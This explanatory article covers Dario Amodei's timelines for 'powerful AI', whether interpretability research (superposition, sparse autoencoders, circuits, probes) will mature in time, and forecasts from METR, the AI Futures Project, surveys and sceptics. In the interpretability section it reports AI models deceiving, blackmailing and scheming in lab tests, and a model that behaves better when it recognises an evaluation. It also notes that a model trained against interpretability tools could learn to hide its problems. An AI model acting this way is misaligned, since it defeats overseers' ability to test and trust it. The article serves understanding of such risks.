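# When a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive, and whether interpretability is keeping up

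## What is predicted, and why interpretability is said to be behind

Interpretability research studies the internal workings of AI models rather than the text, images or actions they produce. Researchers want to know how a model arrives at what it does, partly as science and partly to catch dangerous tendencies before the model goes into use. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has argued that the field may mature too late to serve the second purpose.

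Amodei's argument rests on two forecasts in his April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist "as soon as 2026 or 2027". He also said he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, a true "MRI for AI", within 5 to 10 years, which means between April 2030 and April 2035. Interpretability would therefore lag by a little over two years if the AI systems arrive at the end of 2027 and the MRI in April 2030, and by more than nine if the systems arrive at the start of 2026 and the MRI in April 2035.

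This subtraction is less solid than it looks. "As soon as" marks the early edge of what Amodei thought possible, while "5 to 10 years" is a range he would put money on, and only if the field keeps to its current trajectory. He had been just as guarded the first time he gave a date. Powerful AI could come as early as 2026, wrote Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024, though he also saw ways it could take much longer. That caveat, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible*, amounted to admitting that he had no clear timeline. Should powerful AI turn up in 2036, interpretability could be ready for it, and neither of Amodei's statements would have been wrong. (By January 2026 he was putting the early edge one to two years away.)

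### What counts as powerful AI

Amodei avoids the common term "artificial general intelligence", which he finds imprecise and loaded with science fiction, and writes "powerful AI" instead. He defined it in the 2024 essay, and Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeated the definition in full. It describes a model, or several models working together, with these properties:

- Skill: it is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
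- Interfaces: it can use everything a person working remotely can use, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet, and it does so better than the most capable humans. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- Autonomy: it takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and finishes them alone, asking for clarification where a good employee would.
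- Copies: the computers that trained it can run millions of instances of it, which can work separately or collaborate. Amodei matched this number to the computing clusters that he expected by about 2027.
- Speed: it absorbs information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, although the physical world or other software may hold it up.

Speed is the easiest of these to check, and by Amodei's estimate, AI systems were already fast enough in 2024. They could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. Larger models run more slowly and newer chips run faster, and he judged that the two effects had roughly cancelled out. The number of copies can also be calculated, from how many chips a developer owns and how many one instance needs. Neither figure helps much in predicting when the threshold will be reached, because a million fast copies of a mediocre model would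 meet both criteria.

In the January 2026 essay, Amodei asked readers to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, as an illustration for a thought experiment about national security. The number is often quoted with the phrase but is not part of its definition. *'Country of geniuses in a data center'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a news report for Fortune, ran under the headline claim that every AI cluster will have the brainpower of 50 million Nobel Prize winners.

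Researchers can measure autonomy by timing how long a skilled person needs for a task and then testing whether a model can complete it. The research organisation METR does this, and the resulting figure is called a model's time horizon. In January 2026 Amodei cited METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model, could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability. His definition requires a model to handle tasks that take weeks. It also requires the model to work much as a smart employee would, which suggests a success rate well above 50%. Any arrival date estimated from time horizons therefore depends heavily on the success rate required, which Amodei does not specify.

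Skill is the hardest part of the definition to make precise. Mathematicians can check a proof, but there is no agreed test for an extremely good novel. Three of the five fields Amodei lists, mathematics, programming and engineering, have no Nobel Prize, so the comparison with a Nobel winner can't be taken literally there. "Most relevant fields" also leaves open which fields count. The definition requires every property at once, so on a strict reading it isn't met until the last one is achieved. Amodei thinks this matters little because models, though their strengths are uneven compared with humans', are advancing fairly uniformly along every dimension. If so, progress on the measurable parts is a fair guide to the rest. Otherwise, a system could pass every test of speed, number and autonomy while people still disagreed about whether it was skilled enough.

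### Why a trained model is opaque

Nobody writes a language model's answers the way a programmer writes a video game character's lines. Developers choose an architecture, training data and a training algorithm, and the algorithm then adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well. Training determines what those numbers come to represent. Chris Olah, who co-founded Anthropic with Amodei and others, likes to say that such systems are grown more than they are built. He was also among the first to attempt a systematic account of everything inside a network, an approach now known as mechanistic interpretability.

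The natural first step in interpreting a network is to study its neurons, the basic units, each of which outputs a single number for each input. This worked fairly well in networks that recognise images. Between 2014 and 2020, researchers found neurons that responded to wheels and neurons that responded to cars, and showed that the car detector responded when wheel detectors beneath it were active. In language models, according to Amodei, Anthropic's researchers found some neurons with a clear meaning, but the vast majority responded to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts.

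The leading explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated in very small networks. The idea is that a network stores a concept as a direction, meaning a particular pattern of activity across many neurons. A layer of a hundred neurons has room for only a hundred directions at exact right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are almost at right angles. A network using these directions can hold more concepts than it has neurons, and each neuron then takes part in many concepts. The drawback is that when one concept is active, others whose directions partly align with its own appear slightly active too. This interference stays low as long as concepts are rare. For example, most sentences are not in French and most do not mention a dog, so those two concepts seldom interfere with each other.

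Elhage and colleagues showed the trade-off by training small networks to pack five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were present all the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. They suggested that real networks may be noisy simulations of much larger ones in which every concept has its own neuron, but warned that it was very unclear how much of their result carries over from toy networks to real ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, also describes networks as compressed versions of larger ones.

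A neuron with mixed meanings does not prove superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that concepts can sit at right angles to each other and still look jumbled if their directions do not line up with the neurons. The survey also shows that how well features can be recovered depends on the method used to read them. When two rare features share a single dimension, a method that can cut off small values recovers both almost perfectly as they become rarer. Any purely linear method misses at least half of the variation in each, even though the information is there.

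### Features, sparse autoencoders, circuits and probes

Interpretability researchers call a direction a feature when it corresponds to a concept that a person can recognise. To find features, they often use a sparse autoencoder, a small second network trained on recordings of the first network's internal activity. The autoencoder must represent each recording with a few entries from a very large dictionary, then rebuild the original from those entries alone. This limit on the number of entries tends to separate concepts that are mixed together in the recordings. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance. A person or another AI model then looks at what each entry responds to and writes a label.

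Some of the labels are surprisingly specific. Amodei mentions one feature for hedging or hesitating, literally or figuratively, and another for genres of music that express discontent. Researchers can also turn a feature up or down to see how the model's behavior changes. When Anthropic amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature in one of its models, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. But Amodei estimates that by 2025 researchers had found only a small fraction of the features present.

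A circuit is a group of connected features that together carry out a step of the model's computation. Amodei's example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The feature for Dallas triggers the feature for Texas, and Texas together with "capital" triggers Austin. A researcher who traces the circuit can see the intermediate step, which isn't visible in the one-word answer. By April 2025 researchers had traced only a small number of circuits, largely by hand, and Amodei expected there to be millions.

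To build a probe, a researcher chooses a property in advance, such as whether a statement is false, collects examples with and without it, and trains a simple classifier to distinguish the two groups using the model's internal activity. This method is direct, but it finds only what researchers thought to look for. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale, from the mere presence of a feature in the network to an explanation of the network's computation, and they place a successful probe near the bottom. It shows that the information can be read from the model's activity, but not whether the model uses it. To support a claim near the top, researchers have to change the feature and measure how the model's behaviour changes.

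Sparse autoencoders have their own weaknesses. They can split one of the network's features into several dictionary entries, and an entry with a fitting description may have no effect on what the network does. So if an entry labelled "deception" becomes active, that is a reason to investigate the model, but it falls well short of showing that the model deceives.

### The argument for an internal check

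Amodei argues that because training produces mechanisms nobody designed, it may also produce a capacity to deceive people or an inclination to seek power. In April 2025 he conceded that nobody had solid evidence of either in real-world conditions, and he sympathised both with those who found the theoretical arguments compelling and with those who found them laughable. In January 2026 he listed deception, blackmail and scheming among the behaviours that developers had already seen, mostly in laboratory tests, but he still rejected the view that such behaviour is inevitable.

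The next claim is that testers cannot settle the matter from a model's outputs, because they are looking for deceit and a deceitful model's answers are poor evidence of it. Amodei compares such testing to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may be informative but is obviously unreliable. Reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, does not remove the difficulty. Fortune (2025), in a report on Anthropic's research, noted frequent evidence that this reasoning might not match the steps the model takes. Anthropic gives that mismatch as an example of the problems its interpretability team wants to find because they are hard to see from outside.

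The best support for the claim came after the 2025 essay. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise that it was being tested during some pre-release evaluations. Its interpretability team then altered a test model's internal activity to make it take the situation as real, and the model behaved worse. Amodei gives no figures, so the size of the effect is hard to judge from his account. Still, if a model behaves better when it recognises a test, passing that test is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

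Amodei concludes from this that developers need a check that does not rely on the model's behaviour. In 2026 he compared such a check to opening a clockwork watch that ticks normally today and seeing a weakness in its mechanism that will stop it next month. Similarly, somebody who understands a model's mechanism could in principle work out what it would do in situations that testers cannot stage.

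Amodei argues that interpretability has to stay independent of training, and compares it to a test set in machine learning. Developers normally train a system on one part of their data, the training set, and hold back another part, the test set, to find out whether the system has learned the task or only memorised the examples. The test works only if the system has never trained on the held-back data. In the comparison, the training set stands for the methods developers use to shape a model's conduct. On this view, developers should be very hesitant to train a production model directly on what interpretability tools show, because a model rewarded when the tools find no problems may learn to produce that result whatever else is going on inside it. They should also avoid consulting the tools too often during one production run, because each correction made in response makes the test slightly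 less independent, though this happens much more slowly than with direct training.

This advice is in tension with the medical comparison in the same essay, in which a doctor scans, treats, scans again and adjusts the treatment. An MRI is useful to a doctor because it can be repeated, but using a test set that way gradually spoils it. Amodei does not say how many rounds are too many. This also matters for timing, because a tool that developers may consult only sparingly has to be good when they first rely on it.

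The last step of the argument sets a deadline. Powerful AI would be central to the economy and national security and would act with a great deal of autonomy, so Amodei considers it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how it works. He concludes that interpretability must mature before such AI arrives. But he adds that the contest is not all-or-nothing, because every advance improves the chance of catching a problem, and that interpretability is not the only way to reduce risk. One could therefore accept the earlier steps and still hold that incomplete interpretability tools, combined with close monitoring and restrictions on what models may do, would be enough for the first powerful systems. The argument shows that an internal check would be valuable. How good the check must be, and by when, depends on how well the other safeguards work, and the 2025 essay hardly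 discusses them.

Amodei's argument is also circular, as he half acknowledges. He thinks that truly compelling evidence of danger from autonomous AI would make a slowdown just barely possible, and that interpretability is the most likely source of that evidence. The field would therefore have to succeed to produce the best reason for giving it more time. In the meantime, he proposes more researchers, rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and controls on chip exports to China. The controls might give democratic countries a lead of one or two years, part of which could be used for interpretability. By his own dates, devoting a full two-year lead to interpretability would nearly close the gap on the shortest estimate and leave about seven years on the longest. Amodei has a stake in the matter, since his company builds the systems he warns about and, he writes, hopes to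 turn interpretability into a commercial advantage.

### The 2027 target

Anthropic also set itself a nearer goal. By 2027, Amodei wrote, the company wanted to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". This goal is much weaker than the MRI, so it is consistent with his estimate that the MRI would take 5 to 10 years. He describes the MRI as a "brain scan" that would work on even very advanced AI and have a high probability of identifying a wide range of issues: tendencies to lie, power-seeking, vulnerability to users who try to get around a model's safeguards, and the cognitive strengths and weaknesses of the model as a whole. The 2027 goal covers only detection. It does not include explaining why a problem arises or mapping what a model can and cannot do, and it does not mention very advanced systems. Amodei was willing to bet on the MRI but attached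 no probability to the 2027 goal.

Some of the press conflated the two. Gülen (2025) gave the goal accurately in the article, but the title, *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*, describes something much closer to the MRI.

The target's weak point is the word "most". Nobody has a complete list of a model's problems, so nobody can say what share a tool has found, except in experiments where researchers planted the problems. A tool could also catch most ordinary flaws, many of which would show up in behaviour anyway, but miss the rare one that a model conceals. It would arguably meet the target but fail to find the kind of flaw for which Amodei wants an internal check.

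Anthropic's later commitments were even more modest. In February 2026, the company committed to using interpretability by October 1 in a way that produces "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone" (*Previous goals*, 2026). A tool can do this while missing most problems. Even so, Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it would achieve the interpretability parts of the goal, compared with high confidence in the rest, and it warned that applying the techniques to a new frontier model might take longer than the time available before release.

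## When developers, surveyed experts and forecasters expect it

Between October 2024 and November 2026, Amodei's wording about powerful AI grew firmer while his dates moved later. In January 2026, he wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away and that there was a strong chance of it coming very soon. By June, he was writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that we are "likely" to get it if AI's scaling laws continue "for only a year or two longer". Scaling laws are the observed pattern that models improve predictably as developers add computing power and training.

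In February, between those two essays, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel introduced him as someone who thinks the country of geniuses is just a few years away. When Patel asked why Anthropic was not buying far more computing power, Amodei asked in reply what would happen if the geniuses came in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027.

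Amodei's autumn essays are more about the speed of AI progress than about dates. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer. In November, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI was surpassing human capabilities in one domain after another. According to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), published by the partisan news digest Freedom Bunker, he added that today's models cannot build their successors without human involvement but may be able to in the near future.

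| Date of statement | Window given | In calendar terms | Strength of wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | As early as 2026 | January 2026 or later | "Could"; possibly much longer |
| April 2025 | As soon as 2026 or 2027 | January 2026 or later | "Could" |
| January 2026 | As little as 1–2 years | January 2027 to January 2028, or later | "Could"; a "strong chance" of very soon |
| February 2026 | Mid-2027 against mid-2028 | As stated | Hypothetical example |
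| June 2026 | A year or two longer | June 2027 to June 2028 | "Likely", if scaling laws hold |
| November 2026 | Near future (AI that builds its successor unaided) | None | "May" |

Between October 2024 and January 2026, Amodei's earliest possible date slipped by up to a year, from the start of 2026 to the start of 2027. Fifteen months passed between the two forecasts, so if the date slipped by a full year, the threshold came only three months closer. If "as early as 2026" meant December 2026, the date hardly moved.

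Amodei gave June 2028 as a likely date and 2026 as the earliest possible one, so the gap between them doesn't show that his forecast slipped by more than two years. He gave no likely date in 2024, so nobody can say how far that one has moved. The June 2028 forecast is easier to test than his earlier ones. If the scaling laws hold until mid-2028 and powerful AI has not appeared, he will have been wrong about something he called likely.

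### Why Amodei expects it soon, and what he stakes on it

In the February interview, Amodei traced his confidence to "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", a document he wrote in 2017. He argued that clever techniques matter little compared with seven factors: computing power, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep rewarding improvement at any scale, and two factors related to keeping training numerically stable. He told Patel he had seen little since to contradict the hypothesis.

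The newest support comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for reaching a goal. Amodei said that scores on mathematics contests and many other tasks rise in proportion to the logarithm of training time. This makes progress easier to predict but increasingly expensive, because each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the training time again. A forecast based on this pattern therefore also assumes a continued supply of money and chips.

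Patel raised an objection drawn from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. He argued that a system with the core of human learning would not need costly, custom-built practice environments to learn how to use Excel or a web browser, so developers may be scaling the wrong thing. Amodei conceded that models train on trillions of words while people do not, and that he could not fully explain why. He suspected that the difference doesn't matter, because a model starts from random numbers, while a human brain starts with what evolution has given it. He also expects practice on many kinds of task to produce general ability, as training on the whole internet did when training on a narrow set of texts had not. His forecast depends most on whether that happens outside mathematics and code, in fields where answers are harder to check.

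None of this reasoning produces a date by itself. A scaling law predicts that a larger training run will give a better model, but not how large a run would match a Nobel Prize winner. Amodei bases his timing on a rougher progression, in which models have advanced from the level of a smart high school student to that of a college student, then to PhD and professional work, and further still in code. He said this had gone about as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there", which is an error as large as the window he was giving.

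Anthropic had annualised revenue of $14 billion in early 2026 after growing roughly tenfold a year, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks they're taking"*. Amodei said that if he bought $1 trillion of computing power starting at the end of 2027 and revenue came to only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. He is evidently not sure enough of mid-2027 to risk the company on it. But he also expects delays between a breakthrough and the revenue from it, since a new drug, for example, still has to be manufactured and approved. Those delays would justify caution even if he were certain of the date.

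In the prospectus it filed with the US regulator for its stock market flotation, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, as Mowshowitz reported in *AI #193*. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already met it. The prospectus was more cautious than Cotra, although a developer might be expected to predict earlier dates because investors pay for fast progress. Anthropic's staff see unreleased models and internal data that outsiders lack, which is a good reason to listen to them but also makes their claims hard for outsiders to check.

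Anthropic as a company had predicted powerful AI by early 2027. In late 2025 an outsider, Ryan Greenblatt, examined that prediction in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* He gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but complained that it was imprecise and came with no intermediate predictions by which to judge it along the way. He restated it in a form that could be proved wrong, worked out what progress through 2027 would have to look like for it to be on track, and concluded that it was unlikely to come true.

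AI has since progressed faster than Greenblatt expected. In Redwood Research's 2026 post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he wrote that Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 had significantly exceeded his expectations, and that Opus 4.6 had then done so again. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Greenblatt had also expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. METR later estimated a speedup of about 2 times for Anthropic. These misses weaken his case against early 2027, but a model would still have to meet every part of Amodei's definition within a few months for that date to be right.

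OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is a target rather than a prediction, and it covers only one profession. It is evidence of what the company is organising its work around, and it may slip for reasons unrelated to what is technically possible.

### How the AI Futures Project calculates a date

The most detailed public forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research and pass human level in mid-2027. The group's later forecasts come from a mathematical model with published assumptions.

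The model's first milestone is the automated coder. A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The AI only has to be more valuable to the company than the engineers, who may still be useful when the milestone arrives.

The model estimates when this milestone will arrive from how much effective compute an automated coder would require and when a leading developer will have that much. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same result from half the chips, effective compute has doubled. The requirement is hard to estimate because nobody has built an automated coder. The original version used METR's time horizons, assuming that an automated coder would need to manage tasks of a certain length and extrapolating to that length.

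*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) shows how much depends on those choices. Kokotajlo cut the task length he thought an automated coder must handle at 80% reliability from three years of human work to one. He also shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Cutting the requirement to a third removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at the new rate. The faster doubling has a larger effect if the goal is distant, since ten doublings take 55 months at the old rate and 40 at the new one. With these changes and new data, his median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved by a similar amount.

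By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had become openly unhappy with the method. They wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would suffice. Forecasters also disagree strongly about whether the trend should accelerate as effective compute grows, so their predictions diverge widely.

They therefore added two alternatives, one using AI developers' revenue and one, their favourite, using coding uplift, meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no gain at all, so the authors extrapolate the amount above 1. If the uplift today is *u*, an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of *U*, and the excess doubles every *d* months, then the wait in months is

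*d* × log₂[(*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)].

As an invented example, suppose AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast today, an automated coder corresponds to 17 times, and the excess over 1 doubles every six months. The excess then has to grow from 0.5 to 16, which takes five doublings, or 30 months. Raising the requirement from 17 to 33 adds only six months, but a doubling time of eight months instead of six adds ten. The forecast is fairly insensitive to the speedup required and much more sensitive to how fast the speedup is growing now, which is also hard to measure because engineers who use AI choose different work from engineers who don't.

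All three methods gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project found somewhat encouraging. Each author then weighted the methods by judgement, and the model combined them. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three independent studies, because time horizons, uplift and revenue all reflect the same few years of rapid growth at the same few companies. If that growth stalled, all three methods would probably be wrong. The dates are also conditional on developers going as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would postpone the milestones without proving the model wrong.

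### How earlier forecasts have turned out

Kokotajlo's reputation rests largely on "What 2026 Looks Like", a 2021 blog post, written before ChatGPT existed, that described the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, whose author had volunteered on *AI 2027*, praised the post as basically right. He listed some misses, including two events that came sooner than Kokotajlo had forecast. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022 instead of mid-2024, and AI beat humans at the game Diplomacy in 2022 instead of 2025. A predicted rise in AI propaganda did not happen.

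The record of *AI 2027* is harder to score, partly because 2027 was never the project's central estimate. According to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*, the project treated 2027 as the most likely year for automated coding, but Kokotajlo said there that the group's timelines were already longer than that when it published the scenario. Both can be true because the most likely single year can come well before the date by which the chance reaches one half, if the probability is spread thinly over many later years.

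At the end of 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation about three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before coding was fully automated. The new central dates were May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, according to Isshiki (一色), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, a column in the Japanese trade press. Isshiki also attributed the delay to limits on electricity, data centres and chips. Kokotajlo's own estimate at the time was around 2030.

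By August 2026 the project judged that the world was moving at 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. If that pace applied to the whole scenario, human-level AI would arrive between September 2027 and May 2028 instead of mid-2027. The estimate is an average, so it depends on which measures are included. In an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, a critic pointed out that an earlier score of 65% drew mainly on benchmark results and data centre construction. The measured speed-up from AI, which was supposed to drive everything else in the scenario, was only 17% of what had been predicted. Someone from the project replied that AI companies' revenue, then at 80% of the prediction, had since exceeded it.

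### The revisions of November 2026

On 5 November METR reported that AI progress at Anthropic was running at very roughly twice its earlier pace, mostly because of AI itself. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR was right, the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

Their new forecasts cover two later milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which a company has when it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters now expect this in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027. The second is what they call top-expert-dominating AI,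 which could automate all white-collar work. They give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

A three-year change in a median within a few months is evidence about the forecast as well as about the world. Kokotajlo had put only about a 4% chance on the kind of acceleration that occurred, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (*Quickly, There's No Time*), so he should have changed his mind a good deal. But the forecasters name METR's report as their biggest single source, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3. The forecasters also published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the conclusion.

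Other well-known figures in AI safety gave similar warnings. Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board and was speaking for himself, said there was a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted him alongside Cotra, who said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. In three days of lectures and an interview with Patel, Christiano warned of a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until security and alignment had greatly improved. That time frame is again the early end of a range, and "reasonable chance" could mean 10% or 40%.

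Mowshowitz thought some people were overreacting. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%", and said he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also asked why METR's report had changed anyone's forecast so much, when the developers had been describing the same acceleration for months. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz had noted in *AI #190*, in October, that forecast dates were already getting earlier.

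These opinions are not independent. Cotra works at METR and is married to Christiano. Greenblatt thanked Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on his analysis of Anthropic's prediction. People in this group read one another's drafts and revised their dates after the same report, so most of the evidence is in that report. Anthropic redacted the most important part of it as proprietary. According to Mother Jones, the consensus even within this community is that the extreme dangers are more likely a few years away than a few months.

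### What the sceptics dispute

Naam made the most specific objection in November, arguing in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidier tasks than ordinary research involves, because a computer has to be able to mark each attempt as a success or a failure. He wrote that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing far shorter tasks there than the forecasts assume, and that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October. OpenAI's researchers also found only a small increase in the company's rate of progress, on a measure similar to METR's main one.

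Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic has not released anything comparable, so the fast estimate is for Anthropic and the slow ones are for two other companies. Anthropic may be ahead, or METR's measure may overstate its progress, and outsiders can't tell which because of the redactions. This matters a lot for predicting when powerful AI will arrive, because the November forecasts depend on Anthropic's acceleration being real and continuing.

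Mother Jones collected some broader doubts. Recent gains came with huge increases in spending and computing power that may not continue, and models that are better at AI research might still not set off runaway progress. These critics often accept that AI could transform the economy and surpass people in many fields, but they reject the idea that it will happen so quickly.

Yann LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning, goes further and denies that the current kind of system will get there. In September 2026 he was still calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to the French magazine Alliancy. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismissed *AI 2027* when it appeared as "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". Isshiki, who had found the scenario close to fortune-telling, was gentler. He argued that people recognise technological turning points only afterwards,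 so a forecast that names the month is best used as a thought experiment. The same is true of forecasts that name a late month.

### Surveys, forecasting platforms and the problem of definitions

Surveyed experts give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned its panel of AI experts in April and May 2026 and published the results as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert's date was 2050, and the median date among superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, was 2047.

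The condition makes the experts' date look earlier than it is. The median expert's answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), and a 50% chance only some years later. The question also requires agreement among experts, which could come years after the technology.

These experts' timelines may be too long. The institute itself says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This weakens the survey's forecasts, but only somewhat, because an expert can underestimate test scores and still be right that models with good scores will take a long time to do professional work reliably. The panel also answered about six months before METR's report.

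On Metaculus, a website where volunteers submit forecasts and revise them as news comes in, the community's forecast in July 2026 was August 2028 for "weakly general AI", based on about 1,800 people's answers, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", based on about 1,900. The dates are four years apart because the questions set different thresholds. That gap is larger than the change in Amodei's dates since 2024.

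None of these forecasts is about powerful AI exactly as Amodei defines it, and the differences run in both directions:

| Milestone | What it requires | Compared with powerful AI | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | A company would give up its human engineers before its AI | Narrower: software only | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median, April 2026) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would choose AI alone over the best human team without AI | Narrower: AI research only | Likely in 2027 |
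| OpenAI's automated researcher | Automation of AI research | Narrower: AI research only | Target of March 2028 |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Automation of all white-collar work | Closest match, and perhaps broader | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Artificial general intelligence, as surveyed | Better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Broader in coverage, lower in skill | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

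The AI Futures Project expects its milestones to follow one another quickly, since a superhuman AI researcher would work on building more general systems. If so, powerful AI would arrive soon after the superhuman AI researcher. The gap could be years, though, if other fields need data or practice that AI researchers cannot produce on a computer.

Events in late 2026 gave some support to that second possibility. In November a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that the company then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. If the proof stands, it is strong evidence for one item in Amodei's definition, the ability to prove unsolved theorems. But the definition also includes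 writing extremely good novels, and Mowshowitz wrote in the same issue that AI systems remain "remarkably bad" at writing.

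## Projecting dates from measured capability trends

Forecasters' median dates depend partly on judgement. Many of those forecasters start from METR's time horizons, which are measurements, so anyone can redo the arithmetic and see which assumption changes the date.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts its results, describes the procedure:

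1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete each task as quickly as they can. They have about five years' experience on average. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts.
2. The model attempts each task six times, with tools and a limit on time and text. A program scores each attempt, and reviewers then check suspicious ones for cheating.
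3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length.
4. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve.
5. METR plots the horizons of successive models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

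The curve in step 3 can be written as

*p* = 1 / [1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*],

where *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

A two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model works alone for two hours, or that it can do everything a person can in that time. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks lasting from 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

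The doubling time depends on which years the trend line covers. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it found a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Four months, or 122 days, is a reasonable middle value, and MIT Technology Review gave the same figure for the chart in November, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

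A forecast from early 2026 shows how much this choice matters. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes starting from the long-run rate, adding a little for possible acceleration, and arriving at a median horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year. Claude Mythos Preview passed the forecast's 20th percentile, about 15 hours, in March.

All these rates assume that growth stays exponential. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It cannot estimate a ceiling, because the start of an S-shaped curve looks exponential and tiny differences in the data would imply very different ceilings.

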